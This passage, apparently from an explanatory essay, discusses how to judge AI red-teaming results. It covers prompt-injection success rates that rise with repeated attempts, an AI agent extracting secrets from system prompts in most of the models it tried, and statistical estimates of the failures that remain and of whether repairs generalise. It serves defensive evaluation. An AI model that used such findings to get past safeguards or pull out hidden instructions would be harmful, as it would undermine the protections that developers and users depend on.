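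Finding no failures is harder to interpret than finding one, because the result depends on the searcher's skill, budget and access. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, in which one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. A red team with the budget for only one attempt would have missed most of these failures.

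A red-teamer who can inspect or alter a model has more ways to attack it. Davies estimates that models with published weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A company that tests a model only through its public service therefore learns little about what would happen if the weights leaked.

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a human researcher directed an AI agent that tried to extract a secret from each model's instructions, and it succeeded against about eight in ten models. The paper labels a model "pending" if it responded without revealing its secret, which is fairer than calling it secure. The same caution applies to the 129 browser scenarios without a successful attack on Opus 5. They are good evidence of progress against the attackers in that test, but a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

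When red-teamers find no failure, their report should say who searched, for how long and with what access. Developers do not always publish this in a comparable form. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers for GPT-5, or roughly 12 hours per tester on average. These totals give some idea of the effort, but they do not show how many testers were experts or how much time they spent on any one risk.

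### Testing the deployed system

A red team that attacks only the model may find failures that a filter would stop and miss failures that a tool would introduce. The same model can also be more vulnerable in one product than in another. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen and 8.9% when it used other tools. Across all models, though, agents using those other tools were the most vulnerable, so testers could not have predicted Gemini's weakest setting from the average.

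Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from Anthropic's own chat product than without them. Results from the chat product may therefore be too optimistic for a company that builds on the model without those instructions. Anthropic has also tested models against attackers who adapt, separately as coding agents and as agents that use a computer, and has run a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the failures they report.

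Kahn reports that the models in Gray Swan's public Arena have their guardrails in place, while some private exercises use models without them. Testers can attack a model without guardrails to learn what the guardrails have to stop, and attack the full product to check whether they stop it. The test also has to include the customer's own files, tools and permissions, since a combination of these may cause the failure, but a contest in a simulated office cannot include every customer's installation.

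### When should the search stop?

Many failures can still remain when a search stops finding new ones often. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gives an example. Several AI models, each allowed the same amount of output, searched 12 parts of Windows for security bugs. A Grok model found 18 different bugs in the first third of its budget, 6 in the second and 1 in the last. Another model, Sol, found 43 in a single third, more than Grok found altogether, so Grok's slowdown did not mean that few bugs remained.

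Grok's search cost $4,100 in total and Sol's cost $4,300, or about $164 and $37 per bug. These bugs were in ordinary software, and a search for failures in AI systems may go differently. Still, a falling rate of discovery may reflect the limits of one searcher rather than a lack of remaining faults. On average, each model inspected only between 9% and 27% of the functions in a target.

#### Estimating what remains

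A better estimate uses failures that have appeared exactly once. Suppose users report 200 failures, and 12 of these are of kinds that nobody else has reported. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next report has a 12/200, or 6%, chance of revealing a new kind. If a kind makes up a share $p$ of all reports, its chance of appearing exactly once among $n$ reports is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Writing $s$ for the number of kinds seen once and summing over all kinds,

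$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac sn\right]=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1},\qquad \text{expected unseen share}=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n.$$

The two are almost equal when each kind is rare, and the estimate on the left is never smaller. To get the risk per use instead of the share of new kinds among failures, $n$ has to count all uses, not only failures.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend this estimate as an upper limit for deciding when to release software, but it is an upper limit only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer who stops testing as soon as the estimate looks low enough will often stop on a sample where it is too low. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart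 criterion for k-means++* (2026) makes a similar point about using the estimate to decide when to stop repeating a calculation, since it varies a lot in small samples.

The estimate also depends on who produced the reports, because it describes what the same source, whether ordinary users or a search program, might find next. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, the automatic testing of software with large numbers of generated inputs. After 100 hours of one search, the estimated chance that the next input would reveal something new was about two in 100 million. That is a reason to stop running that program, but a different program might still find a bug quickly.

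Guided search creates a further problem because its earlier results change what it tries next. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a search can provide when it finds no bugs, and calls for better statistical methods to answer that question. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work showing that existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk in guided fuzzing.

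Comparing two teams' findings gives another estimate of how many failures remain. Suppose one team finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are found by both. If the teams searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the total would be about $40\times30/20=60$. Together they have found 50, so about 10 would remain. But if both teams mainly find the easy failures, their lists overlap more than this calculation assumes, and the estimate is too low. Knight and Leveson's programmers made errors on the same difficult cases, and red teams with similar training may overlook the same failures.

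It seems sensible to set a red-teaming budget before the search begins and to bring in a different kind of searcher before stopping. If the new searcher soon finds serious failures, the first team's lack of recent findings would have been a poor reason to stop.

### Do repairs generalise?

After a red team reports a failure, the developer can train the system to handle that case, but the system may still fail in similar ones. Uesato and colleagues found an example when they replayed past failures. One agent trained to stand no longer fell in any of the situations that had made it fall during training, yet it still fell in others. Replaying old failures is an easy way to check that they have not returned, but passing such a test does not show that the underlying weakness is gone.

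CAISI also found that the upgraded Sonnet resisted old attacks but was still vulnerable to new ones. Scores on old attacks can therefore exaggerate the benefit of a repair. In Dziemian and colleagues' transfer tests, attacks from the contest succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may have done better partly because it was not in the contest, so nobody there had developed attacks against it.

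Some improvements seem to go beyond the known cases. The UK institute's experts were free to look for new attacks, so the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours in the time they needed to succeed is better evidence of this than a higher score on a list of known attacks. It does not show which repair made the difference, and an attacker who worked for a full day could still succeed.

Developers can test a repair by leaving some kinds of failure out of the training data. Suppose a red team finds 40 failures, five of each of eight kinds. If the developer trains on 30 chosen at random and tests on the other ten, most kinds will probably appear in both groups, so the repaired system may pass by recognising close variants of failures it was trained on. Holding back two whole kinds is a harder test, because the repair has to work on kinds of failure that were not in the training data. A new team should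 then search the repaired system, since the repair may have introduced new failures. If the developer later trains on the two held-back kinds as well, the next test will need new ones.
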